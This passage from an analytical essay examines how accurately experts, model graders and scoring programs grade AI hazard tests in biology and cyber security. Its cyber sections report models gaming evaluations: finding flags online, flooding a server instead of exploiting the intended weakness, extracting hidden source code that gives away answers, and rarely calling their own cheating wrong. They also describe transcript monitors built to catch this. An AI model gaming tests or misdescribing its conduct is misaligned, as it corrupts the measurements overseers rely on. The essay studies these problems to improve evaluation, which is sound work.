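The study's size also limits how precisely it could measure agreement. If each of the 48 answers had received a single pass or fail and two biologists had agreed on 43 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for their agreement would run from about 78 to 96 percent, implying an error rate between about 2 and 13 percent. Separate verdicts on each criterion would provide more data, but verdicts on the same answer are not fully independent.

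Averaging the experts' scores also hides their disagreement. If a question has one criterion and two of the three biologists give the point, the reference score is 0.67. A new grader who can give only 0 or 1 will be off by at least a third of the scale, even if they agree with the majority. RAND had three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology grade the same 48 pairs. Their scores differed from the experts' average by 18.7 percent of the scale, and some of that difference may come from disagreement among the experts.

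In another RAND test, an AI agent tries to order DNA through a supplier's software. Three doctoral-level biologists graded the 70 attempts, with one grader per attempt, so the scores can't show how far the experts agreed.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment in which 50 biology experts and 50 students each attempted five tasks. Half of the participants could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. A virologist from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific scored the responses from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second outside expert then confirmed the scores, and a model grader also checked them.

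Confirming a colleague's score is a good way to catch obvious slips, but it is not an independent rating, and OpenAI published no agreement statistic with the results. A participant who missed an early step received no points for the more advanced steps in that section, so two experts who disagreed about that step could end up several points apart. OpenAI also counted how many participants scored at least 8 for accuracy, and a one-point difference near that cutoff can change the count.

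Random grading errors matter less in OpenAI's experiment comparing people with and without GPT-4 than on a chart of model scores, because they affect both groups. The graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4. However, OpenAI found that responses from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer and more detailed, so graders might have guessed who had used it, or preferred longer answers. Average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. A slight preference for long answers could produce a difference as small as the students'.

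For each long-form task, AISI randomly selects five plans that its model grader rated feasible and asks two experts to grade them. The experts downgraded over 70 percent of the petunia plans they checked, but Pencharz and colleagues don't report how often the two experts agreed with each other on these plans.

Five plans would be too few to measure how often experts agree anyway. Even if two experts gave the same verdict on all five, their true agreement rate could be as low as 55 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. They would have to agree on all of 59 plans to show, at the same confidence level, that they agree at least 95 percent of the time. Because AISI selects only plans that the model grader has passed, this check also can't reveal good plans that the grader failed. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of experts helped decide what counts as feasible, and they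 would prefer a consensus of a larger group.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) covers some of the missing information. It recommends that developers report how many graders they used, how they recruited them, whether the graders worked blind, how many scored each answer and how the developers settled disagreements. Developers can meet its minimum requirement on agreement by stating that agreement was high, but for full credit they must give a suitable statistic, such as Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or a Spearman correlation.

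The standard would be more useful if it also required the counts. "High agreement" might mean 90 percent, which is too low for a test where the models score 98 percent. A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it would be 1 for the two graders whose pass rates were 100 and 50 percent.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three safety reports from spring 2025, which predate it. None of the reports met seven of its criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 8 of the 22 criteria that applied to its long-form questions on biological risk, and 11 of the 20 that applied to the open-answer version of ProtocolQA.

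Published agreement figures from neighbouring fields vary widely. The Linux exam graders reached an ICC of 0.949 on work where it is usually clear whether a command does its job. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts rated 75 add-on tools for AI agents in medical research without any scored examples to calibrate them, and their ICC was 0.30. They put only 37 percent of the tools in the same category, although they were within one category of each other for 75 percent.

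A short troubleshooting answer with a detailed reference probably falls somewhere between these two cases. A long laboratory plan is closer to the second because an expert must weigh many interacting choices, but a good rubric can turn some of that judgement into simpler questions. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2017 study which found that cyber security assessments were especially unreliable when only a few experts made them. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 85 percent of the surveyed people who rate the severity of software weaknesses considered the standard rating system inconsistent.

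### What more graders can fix

If three graders vote on each answer, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. With independent errors, the probability of this is:

3e²(1 − e) + e³

If three graders make independent errors and the majority decides, an individual error rate of 5 percent falls to 0.7 percent, and a rate of 2 percent falls to about 0.1 percent. The third grader needs to read only the answers on which the first two disagree, because a third vote can't change the result when they agree. With 5 percent error, the first two disagree on 9.5 percent of answers, so the average answer needs about 2.1 gradings instead of 3. The third grader should score those answers without knowing how the others voted.

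For a rubric with many criteria, graders should vote on each criterion before anyone applies the pass rule. Suppose an answer must meet all ten criteria and each grader wrongly rejects 2 percent of the criteria that an answer meets. A single grader fails a perfect answer 18 percent of the time. If three graders vote on their overall verdicts, they fail it 8.8 percent of the time. If they vote on each criterion instead, they fail it 1.2 percent of the time, because their mistakes usually fall on different criteria.

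Averaging serves the same purpose on a numerical scale. If a single grader's scores have an ICC of R, the average of k graders' scores has a reliability of kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), provided their errors are independent. At the ICC of 0.30 in *MedSkillAudit*, averaging three experts' scores would give a reliability of 0.56, and reaching 0.90 would take 21 experts. Making the rubric clearer would probably cost less than hiring that many experts.

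A split vote can mean that the answer is borderline or that a grader made a mistake. When RAND used HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, it added up three human verdicts of 0 or 1 and treated totals of 1 and 2 as partial compliance. This makes sense for borderline answers, but if one grader misreads a clear refusal, RAND's method counts the refusal as partial compliance.

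Voting can't remove mistakes that the graders share. In the earlier example, each expert was wrong on 5 percent of answers, and they made the same mistake on 2 percent of all answers. If a third expert with the same training joined them, the majority would be wrong on 2.3 percent of answers, about three times the rate for independent graders. Adding more experts with that training would not bring the error rate below 2 percent.

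## How accurate model graders are

Model graders are popular because they are cheap. In RAND's study, a research assistant took about four hours to grade the 48 biology answers, at a cost of $240. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, took 16 seconds and cost 16 cents. At that price, an evaluator can grade every answer from every new model and regrade old answers when the rubric changes. But the estimate leaves out the cost of the expert grades needed to check the model's accuracy.

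### What the grader receives and returns

Sivakumar and colleagues give their model grader for BenchBench-Protocol standing instructions, the task, the rubric and the answer, and ask it about one criterion at a time. RAND's simplest grader gets a single prompt containing an instruction, a description of each possible score, the question and the answer. Some graders also receive a reference answer that would earn full marks.

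A model grader returns a verdict, usually with a short reason. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that asks the grader to judge a yes-or-no criterion as met, unmet or cannot assess, and to give a sentence or two of evidence. The reasons help human reviewers find mistakes, but a model can make up a plausible reason for a verdict it reached some other way. A convincing reason is therefore only weak evidence that the verdict is right.

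Letting the grader mark a criterion as unassessable avoids forced guesses, but the evaluator then needs a rule for scoring that criterion. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, and the grader accepts seven, rejects two and can't assess one. The answer scores 78 percent if the software leaves out the unassessed criterion, 75 percent if it gives half credit and 70 percent if it gives none. With a pass mark of 75 percent, the answer passes under the first two rules and fails under the third.

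A model grader's scores can also depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the quality of the answer. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies three: the order in which the rubric lists the score levels, the labels for those levels, and the score attached to the reference answer. An evaluator who reformats the rubric between two model releases could therefore shift the scores in either direction without changing the criteria.

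### Where model graders go wrong

A grader that doesn't know the field may pass a plan with a fatal flaw because the rubric doesn't mention it, or fail a valid method because it doesn't recognise it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, on college students' chemistry answers. The model agreed with the human graders on 78.0 percent of 819 criterion verdicts. Showing it five graded examples raised agreement to 80.7 percent, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 others wrong.

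A much older and smaller language model, which Sonkar and colleagues had trained on grades from the same course in 2024, reached 86.8 percent agreement with the human graders. It may have scored higher without knowing more chemistry, because training on these grades could teach it what the course's graders tended to accept, including their mistakes. It still disagreed with them on 13 percent of criteria, and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed on about 20 percent. Both rates are far above the 1 to 5 percent per criterion that caused serious trouble under a strict pass rule.

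Model graders also tend to be lenient, which causes false passes. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), Deng, Farber and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, grade students' short answers to science questions. It matched the human label 76 percent of the time when choosing between correct and incorrect, and 57 percent of the time when choosing among five labels. Its most common mistake was confusing correct with partially correct answers, in both directions. Overall, it was more lenient than the humans, and it often labeled irrelevant answers partially correct.

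One leniency error that matters especially for hazard tests is crediting an answer with reasoning that appears only in the reference answer. Deng and colleagues replaced some students' answers with a single word such as "solution", or with an instruction to award full marks. The grader rejected over 90 percent of these, but sometimes made this error when it accepted one. A vague troubleshooting answer could benefit in the same way, because the grader is given the correct diagnosis and can read the vague answer as a version of it.

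Fluent or long answers can get credit they don't deserve, which also produces false passes. In a test on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70 percent of the answers that were too short but only 14 percent of those that were too long. A grader can't penalise padding it doesn't notice, though this result doesn't prove that the model rewards length. Its normalised scores in this test were also 0.17 too high on average.

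Long answers often deserve their higher scores because they meet more criteria, so a correlation between length and score isn't evidence of bias. *Skewed Score* deals with this by modelling human and model grades of the same answers together. If a model grader gives higher scores than humans do, and the gap widens as answers get longer, the model is giving credit for length that the humans don't give. The evaluator needs human grades for answers of many lengths to detect this.

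Reading a criterion too literally has the opposite effect, because a literal grader can fail a correct answer that uses another name for the same gene. Deng and colleagues tested for this by automatically replacing words in students' answers with synonyms. The synonyms reduced the grader's accuracy more than typing errors did, while paraphrasing had little effect. But some synonyms changed the meaning or made the sentence ungrammatical, so the grader may have been right to reject some of those answers. The small effect of paraphrasing suggests that literal reading is a lesser problem than leniency, at least for short answers in everyday language.

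*Play Favorites* (2025) examines self-bias, which is the tendency of a model grader to give systematically higher scores to its own outputs. It's easy to see self-bias where there is none. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade research reports by three AI systems:

| System that wrote the reports | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
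|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored Google's system 0.118 higher than Claude did, and the gap was even larger for OpenAI's system, so the first gap alone doesn't show favouritism. To avoid mistaking general leniency for favouritism, *Play Favorites* uses a regression that compares a grader's scores for its own outputs with an independent grader's scores, after adjusting for how strict each grader is overall.

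If a grader is biased towards models from its own family, those models get more false passes than their competitors. This distorts comparisons between developers and any trend line that mixes their models. A trend line for one developer's models is distorted less if the bias stays constant, since all the scores rise together. Sivakumar and colleagues use GPT-5.6 Terra to grade every model on BenchBench-Protocol, so differences in strictness between graders can't affect the ranking, but any bias towards other OpenAI models would remain in the scores.

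A model grader may also refuse to grade hazardous text, because safety training teaches models to avoid it. Graders probably refuse right and wrong answers at different rates.

A correct answer to a dangerous question usually contains more hazardous detail than a wrong one, so the grader is more likely to refuse to score it. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct, and the grader refuses to score 10 of those and none of the others. If missing grades count as 0, those 10 correct answers are wrongly marked as fails and the observed pass rate is 40 percent. Leaving them out gives 40 of 90, or 44 percent, which is still below the true rate of 50 percent.

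Graders can fail to return a verdict for other reasons. Saju and colleagues (2025), whom Deng and colleagues cite, found that models often gave no response when checking facts, especially on unfamiliar topics and in less widely used languages.

Running the same grader repeatedly does little to correct most of these errors. Deng and colleagues ran theirs ten times on each answer and kept only verdicts on which enough of the runs agreed. When the grader chose between correct and incorrect, raising the required agreement from 55 to 95 percent increased accuracy only from 77.4 to 81.1 percent and reduced the share of answers with a verdict from 98.2 to 85.6 percent. With ten runs, 95 percent agreement requires all ten to match, so even unanimous verdicts differed from the human label about 19 percent of the time.

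### RAND's comparison of grading methods

RAND's 2026 study tested whether more elaborate instructions make model graders more accurate. It compared five methods:

- The single-rubric method puts the whole rubric in one prompt and asks for one score.
- The list-of-items method asks about each item separately, records a 0 or 1, and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria, then fits their weights to a set of graded examples.
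- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric with detailed decision rules, examples and an expert persona. For school essays, the new rubric told the grader to be "Dr. Elena Vargas", an assessment specialist with a PhD.
- DSPy, a software library, tries variations of the prompt and keeps those that produce the smallest error on a set of graded examples.

The examples for decomposition and DSPy were synthetic. GPT-4.1 wrote each answer, which was meant to deserve a particular score, and o4-mini graded it. RAND kept the answer only if o4-mini's grade matched the intended score and the text wasn't too similar to an existing answer. An expert then reviewed the set and corrected wrong grades.

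Five models served as graders on four datasets. BioTAQ is the set of 48 biology answers that three biologists graded, and TwistDNA is the set of 70 logs from AI agents trying to order DNA. HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, which RAND scored from 0 to 3 for compliance. PERSUADE contributed 235 argumentative essays by school students, scored from 1 to 6. RAND measured accuracy by normalised mean absolute error, the average distance from the expert score as a share of the scale. These are the results for the single-rubric method:

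| Grader | BioTAQ | TwistDNA | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.134 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.041 | 0.114 | 0.128 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.105 | 0.146 | 0.129 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.060 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Non-expert humans | 0.187 | – | – | 0.159 |

GPT-4.1's error of 0.098 on HarmBench is about 0.3 points on the four-level scale. If it was never off by more than one level, it gave the wrong level to about 29 percent of the responses. On TwistDNA, which is scored from 0 to 6, its errors add up to 16 points over the 70 logs.

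The choice of model mattered most on BioTAQ, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's error was more than twice GPT-4.1's. On the essays, all five models' errors were within 0.02 of each other. This fits the idea that the graders differ in accuracy because they differ in specialised knowledge, although with 48 answers the margins of error are wide. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-4.1's error on BioTAQ runs from 0.086 to 0.163.

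The more elaborate methods rarely helped. For GPT-4.1, the errors were:

| Method | BioTAQ | TwistDNA | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.134 |
| List of items | 0.144 | 0.086 | – | – |
| Criteria decomposition | – | – | 0.235 | 0.136 |
| Metaprompting | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 | 0.131 |
| DSPy | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 | 0.202 |

RAND suspects that DSPy fitted the prompts too closely to the synthetic examples, which probably didn't resemble the real answers. Some of the errors may simply come from graders giving every log the same score. With DSPy prompts, four of the five models had an error of exactly 0.188 on TwistDNA, and their differences from the baseline grader had identical standard errors, so the four models' scores were probably identical. If they did give every log the same score, a grader could get an error of 0.188 without reading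 the logs, which is a useful comparison for GPT-4.1's error of 0.038.

Splitting up the rubric seemed to help weaker graders. On BioTAQ, the list-of-items method lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and also helped both mini models, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse with it. RAND warns that most of these differences could be due to chance. It recommends using a single rubric by default, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues and *Autorubric* present criteria one at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that when criteria are presented together, a grader's judgment of one affects its judgment of the next. RAND's results don't rule this out for long rubrics, since the list-of-items method's error fell as the lists grew, but there was only one question at each of the longest list lengths.

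RAND's headline result is that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this was relative to weak graders (GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and an older model called Prometheus on HarmBench). The comparison with non-expert humans is more useful, but its result is less clear. In a regression on BioTAQ with three runs of GPT-4.1, the model's error was 5.3 points lower than that of the three research assistants, a statistically significant difference. After RAND adjusted for differences between individual graders, the gap was 1.5 points and no longer significant.

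The baseline error in the adjusted regression is 0.137, which is probably the error of one of the three assistants. If so, that assistant was nearly as accurate as GPT-4.1, and the other two had an average error of about 0.21. RAND calculated that the study could reliably detect only differences of 8 points or more, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 and the non-experts were equally accurate. On the essays, GPT-4.1's 3-point advantage remained significant after the adjustment.

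RAND suggests that its datasets may be unable to measure further improvement because of wrong reference labels, ambiguous questions or missing information. It gives the error rates as "0.4 to 0.12", but the lowest errors for the four datasets run from 0.038 to 0.120, so the first number is probably a misprint for 0.04. The risk of wrong labels is most serious for TwistDNA, where only one expert graded each log. The study counts an error against GPT-4.1 if it read a log correctly but the expert misread it, and counts no error if both misread it in the same way.

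The results also come from old models. Mistral-7B, which generated the BioTAQ answers, is far weaker than the models that hazard tests now cover, and error rates on its answers may not carry over to stronger models. The graders date from 2024 and 2025. RAND left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because they cost more and their verdicts are harder to reproduce. A current grader would probably be better at biology, but it would also have to grade more sophisticated answers.

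### What an average error leaves out

Mean absolute error limits how far a grader can shift an average score. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average score but not in the mean absolute error, so:

|average of (grader score − expert score)| ≤ average of |grader score − expert score|

GPT-4.1's error of 0.120 on BioTAQ therefore means that its average score could match the experts' average or differ from it by up to 12 percentage points in either direction.

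For a forecast near the top of the scale, the false-fail rate (a) and the false-pass rate (b) matter more, and mean absolute error doesn't reveal them. Suppose three graders mark answers pass or fail, and half the answers are correct. All three have a mean absolute error of 0.04:

| False-fail rate (a) | False-pass rate (b) | Score when half the answers are correct | Score when all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
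| 8% | 0% | 46% | 92% |
| 4% | 4% | 50% | 96% |
| 0% | 8% | 54% | 100% |

A perfect model would score from 92 to 100 percent depending on which of these graders the evaluator used, but the graders would appear equally accurate in a study that reported only their error of 0.04.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the evaluator can recover both rates by also reporting the signed error, which is the grader's pass rate minus the experts' pass rate. If θ is the true pass rate, then:

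mean absolute error = aθ + b(1 − θ)

signed error = b(1 − θ) − aθ

If the mean absolute error is 4 percent and the signed error is −2 percentage points, then 3 percent of all answers are false fails and 1 percent are false passes. If half the answers are correct, the grader fails 6 percent of the correct answers (a) and passes 2 percent of the incorrect ones (b).

RAND charts each grader's signed error, but its datasets use multi-level scores, so this calculation doesn't work on them directly. Someone would first have to choose a pass mark and compare the verdicts answer by answer. If the pass mark is 70 percent, a two-point error can change the verdict on an answer that deserves 69, while a 30-point error on a very bad answer may change nothing. Even then, the BioTAQ answers could support only a rough estimate of *a*, because a model as weak as Mistral-7B probably wrote few answers that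 deserved to pass.

### How evaluators check the graders they use

In 2025, Persaud and colleagues reported that a model grader performed on par with human experts, a stronger claim than any in RAND's 2026 study. They based it on preliminary checks of the grader, which scored 11 models, and called for a more rigorous study. They also planned to add techniques and questions and to improve how the rubrics handle the order of steps. If a rubric only lists the steps, an expert or a model that follows it can give full marks to an answer with the right steps in the wrong order.

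A fair test of parity with experts would leave out one expert at a time and compare how far that expert's scores and the model's scores each are from the average of the other two experts. If the distances were about equal, the model could stand in for an expert. The 2026 result for GPT-4.1 gives only the model's distance from the average of all three experts, so it doesn't provide this comparison.

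BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) tests whether a model can find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail while ignoring harmless changes. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes the test as open-ended and model-graded, but its description includes no validation of the grader. The four models in that report scored between 12.5 and 25.0 percent, with margins of 2 to 3 points. Because most answers were wrong, false passes are the main concern. A grader that passed 3 percent of wrong answers and made no other mistakes would account for 2.7 points of the lowest score, more than that score's margin of 2.3 points.

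For its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI graded answers to long-form questions on biological threats with a version of o1-preview from before safety measures were added, which probably reduced refusals to grade. OpenAI validated the grader's agreement with a trusted biosecurity expert and used the expert's feedback to adjust the rubric and improve the grader, but the card gives no agreement figure. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes the same procedure in the same words.

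Working with an expert in this way should remove obvious faults. But if OpenAI measured agreement on the answers it had used to revise the rubric, the agreement rate would be too high, because the revisions would have fixed the disagreements on those answers. A separate set of answers would avoid this. Keeping the same grader for both cards made their scores easier to compare, although o1-preview was by then older than the models it was grading.

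Both cards explain how OpenAI adapted ProtocolQA into an open-answer test and had 19 scientists with PhDs set a baseline, but neither reports a check of the grader. The GPT-5 card also reports no grader check for TroubleshootingBench. On that test, GPT-5's main reasoning model scored one percentage point higher than o3, or about one and a half questions out of 156, so two grading mistakes could reverse their order. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 still includes both tests.

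The ChatGPT agent card discloses more about scoring problems in other tests. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the agent scored 91.4 percent and the older o3 scored 95.4 percent. OpenAI investigated and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading rubric, such as facts that Wikipedia may have wrong, so the better answer was marked incorrect. The card doesn't state how much of the four-point gap these cases explain.

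Another test measured how often the agent asked for confirmation before taking an action that required it. The agent scored 91.0 percent, but OpenAI observed that a large fraction of the failures were false. If half were false, the true rate would be 95.5 percent.

OpenAI also made the grader stricter between two releases. It estimates that the earlier deep research model would score about 3 percent lower under the new grader on a test of expert tasks in many languages. The system card lists that model's old scores unadjusted, so a forecaster who plotted both models' scores would underestimate the newer model's progress.

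## Scoring cyber tasks

Many cyber tests need no model grader. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. A program scores each task by checking for the hidden text, or flag, so a fluent wrong answer earns nothing. Models are also very unlikely to guess a flag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its logs from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, and found that every model had tried to guess a flag at least once and none had succeeded.

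Other tests check for a defined state instead of a string. In CVE-Bench, a model tries to attack a web application through a known weakness, and a program monitors the target server for a specific effect, such as a new file or a crash. HCAST, a set of 189 software, machine-learning and cyber tasks, has a scoring program for each task. According to *Think Fast* (2026), most of these programs return pass or fail, and the rest return a score that a threshold converts to pass or fail.

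A program that compares a submitted flag with the correct one makes almost no mistakes. But the test can still be broken, or a model can find the flag without using the skill the task is meant to measure.

### Broken tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an AISI cyber task that was accidentally misconfigured and impossible to solve. In a set of 71 tasks, one such task would limit a model that solved all the others to a score of 98.6 percent.

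Some faults affect only some runs. In an early version of CVE-Bench, the web application and the scoring program could start in the wrong order, so a run's result depended partly on timing. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they fixed both this problem and timeouts that were too short.

In January, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its suite and changed the definitions of 40 others. These changes affected almost a third of the suite, which suggests that faults are common even in carefully built tests. The usual reasons were a confusing description, an easy way to cheat or an error in the scoring program. METR doesn't break the total down by reason, so the share with scoring errors is unknown.

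A task that no model has solved may be very hard or broken. An honest solution by a person or a model shows that it isn't broken. AISI's suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, so one broken task among them would cut a perfect model's score on long tasks to 83 percent. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six on every attempt, so none of them is broken.

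A model can also fail because it runs out of tokens. AISI normally allows 2.5 million per task. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks every time, and with the limit removed it solved the sixth every time too. Its failures on the sixth task were scored correctly under the test's rules, but they would be misleading evidence of what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they compared on the 71 tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

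### Passing by the wrong route

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported that models had passed by cheating in 0.3 percent of runs on Cybench and 4.8 percent on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On Cybench, GPT-5 and o3 found the flags by searching the internet for accounts of past competitions. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular weakness to trap a server in an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead. The server stopped responding, and the grading program recorded a pass.

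The 4.8 percent is a share of all runs, so it understates the false-pass rate (b), which counts only runs that deserved to fail. If c is the share of all runs that passed by cheating and θ is the true pass rate, then:

b = c / (1 − θ)

If a model legitimately solves 20 percent of the tasks and c is 4.8 percent, then b is 6 percent. The model would score 24.8 percent, and nearly one in five of its passes would be false. CAISI describes its figures as lower bounds because its search may have missed some cases. The errors were concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, where several models had found the same loophole.

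Zhu and colleagues found larger errors in their own scoring of CVE-Bench. Three tasks required the agent to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the scoring program checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves. The researchers became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept solving one of the harder tasks. Fixing the check lowered agents' success rates by up to 10 percent.

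In nine other tasks, the program searched the database log for a certain command, and an agent could pass by placing the command where it would never run. Agents now have to extract data from a specified column, which lowered success rates by up to 32.5 percent. In two more tasks, a failed login had counted as a success. The tighter checks could wrongly fail some agents, for example one that breaks into the database but doesn't retrieve the specified data.

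Whether an unintended solution should count as a failure depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Flooding a server takes it offline, but doesn't show that a model can exploit the vulnerability being tested. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, judges solutions by the evaluator's intent, not by whether the model understood the rules. This matters because the rules were sometimes unclear. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the old CVE-Bench prompt didn't state that models had to use the specified vulnerability. The new prompt states that they must use it and that any other route will count as a failure.

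### Judging transcripts and reports

To find out how a model obtained a flag, someone has to read the transcript of everything the model did. Asking the model is no substitute, because in AISI's experiments models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Transcripts are long, so evaluators use other models to search them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a panel of three models. Each model reads the transcript with a rubric and the intended solution, then rates from 1 to 10 its confidence that it has found cheating. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of 5 or more, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. The models had raised many false alarms on capture-the-flag tasks, where flags can be hidden in many ways, until CAISI gave them the intended solutions.

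AISI used a similar monitor on five recent models and found that all of them attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, many of which may have failed, so they are not false-pass rates. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

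CAISI and AISI don't give error rates for their reviewers in these accounts. AISI tested its monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how many cases it misses, but doesn't report the result. If the monitor caught 90 percent of cheating runs, it would have missed about seven of GPT-5.4's. If all seven were scored as successes and the manual review also missed them, they would add 1.5 percentage points to the model's score.

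Reviewing transcripts removes false passes but can add false fails. Suppose 5 percent of runs without an honest solution pass by a shortcut, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of those shortcuts but also rejects 2 percent of honest solutions. A model that honestly solves 20 percent of the tasks scores 24 percent before review and the correct 20 percent after it. But a model that honestly solves 98 percent scores about 96 percent after review, which is 0.70 logits too low. Having people confirm every flagged run, as CAISI did for successful cheating, should prevent most of these false fails.

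Grading written vulnerability reports and attack plans requires even more judgement. The grader of a vulnerability report must decide whether the weakness exists and whether an attacker could use it. The reference answer may omit a real weakness, just as a rubric may omit a valid method. An evaluator can avoid much of this judgement by requiring a working demonstration that a program can test, but a plan for a whole attack is hard to test without carrying it out.

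### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend more on how it scores cheating than on anything else. METR reports a time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form:

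logit(P) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert t hours, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had for any other public model in the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

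| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. The interval for the lowest estimate excludes the other two because it reflects chance variation in tasks and runs but not the choice of scoring rule.

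METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it doubts that the model is far ahead of its competitors, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe.

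Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR detecting the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and decide the final scores. Its description of the process omits how often the reviewers agree. Any missed cheating would still count as success and raise the estimate.

None of the three figures is a time horizon for cyber tasks. METR's suite now has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR doesn't report how many tasks belong to each field or whether GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the cyber ones. Its examples of cheating involve hidden tests and hidden source code, which could come from ordinary programming tasks.

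AISI calculates a time horizon for cyber tasks alone, at 80 percent reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it was 16 minutes. AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly because newer models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

### Steps and full completions

A pass or fail score for a whole attack also doesn't show how far the model got. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

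Mythos Preview scored 30 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 0 when only full completions counted, compared with 69 and 50 percent when scored by steps. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the difference in the averages therefore comes from the three complete runs.

The steps can also show why a model failed. The same version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. But steps measure progress unevenly, since some are harder than others and a fault in one can block every later step. Neither measure penalises a model for setting off security alerts, which could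 end a real attack.

With only ten runs, one changed verdict has a large effect on the completion rate. If a reviewer ruled one of Mythos Preview's three completions illegitimate, the rate would fall from 3 of 10 to 2 of 10, a loss of 0.54 logits. Changing the verdict on one step in one run would move the average by a tenth of a step, or about 0.01 logits.

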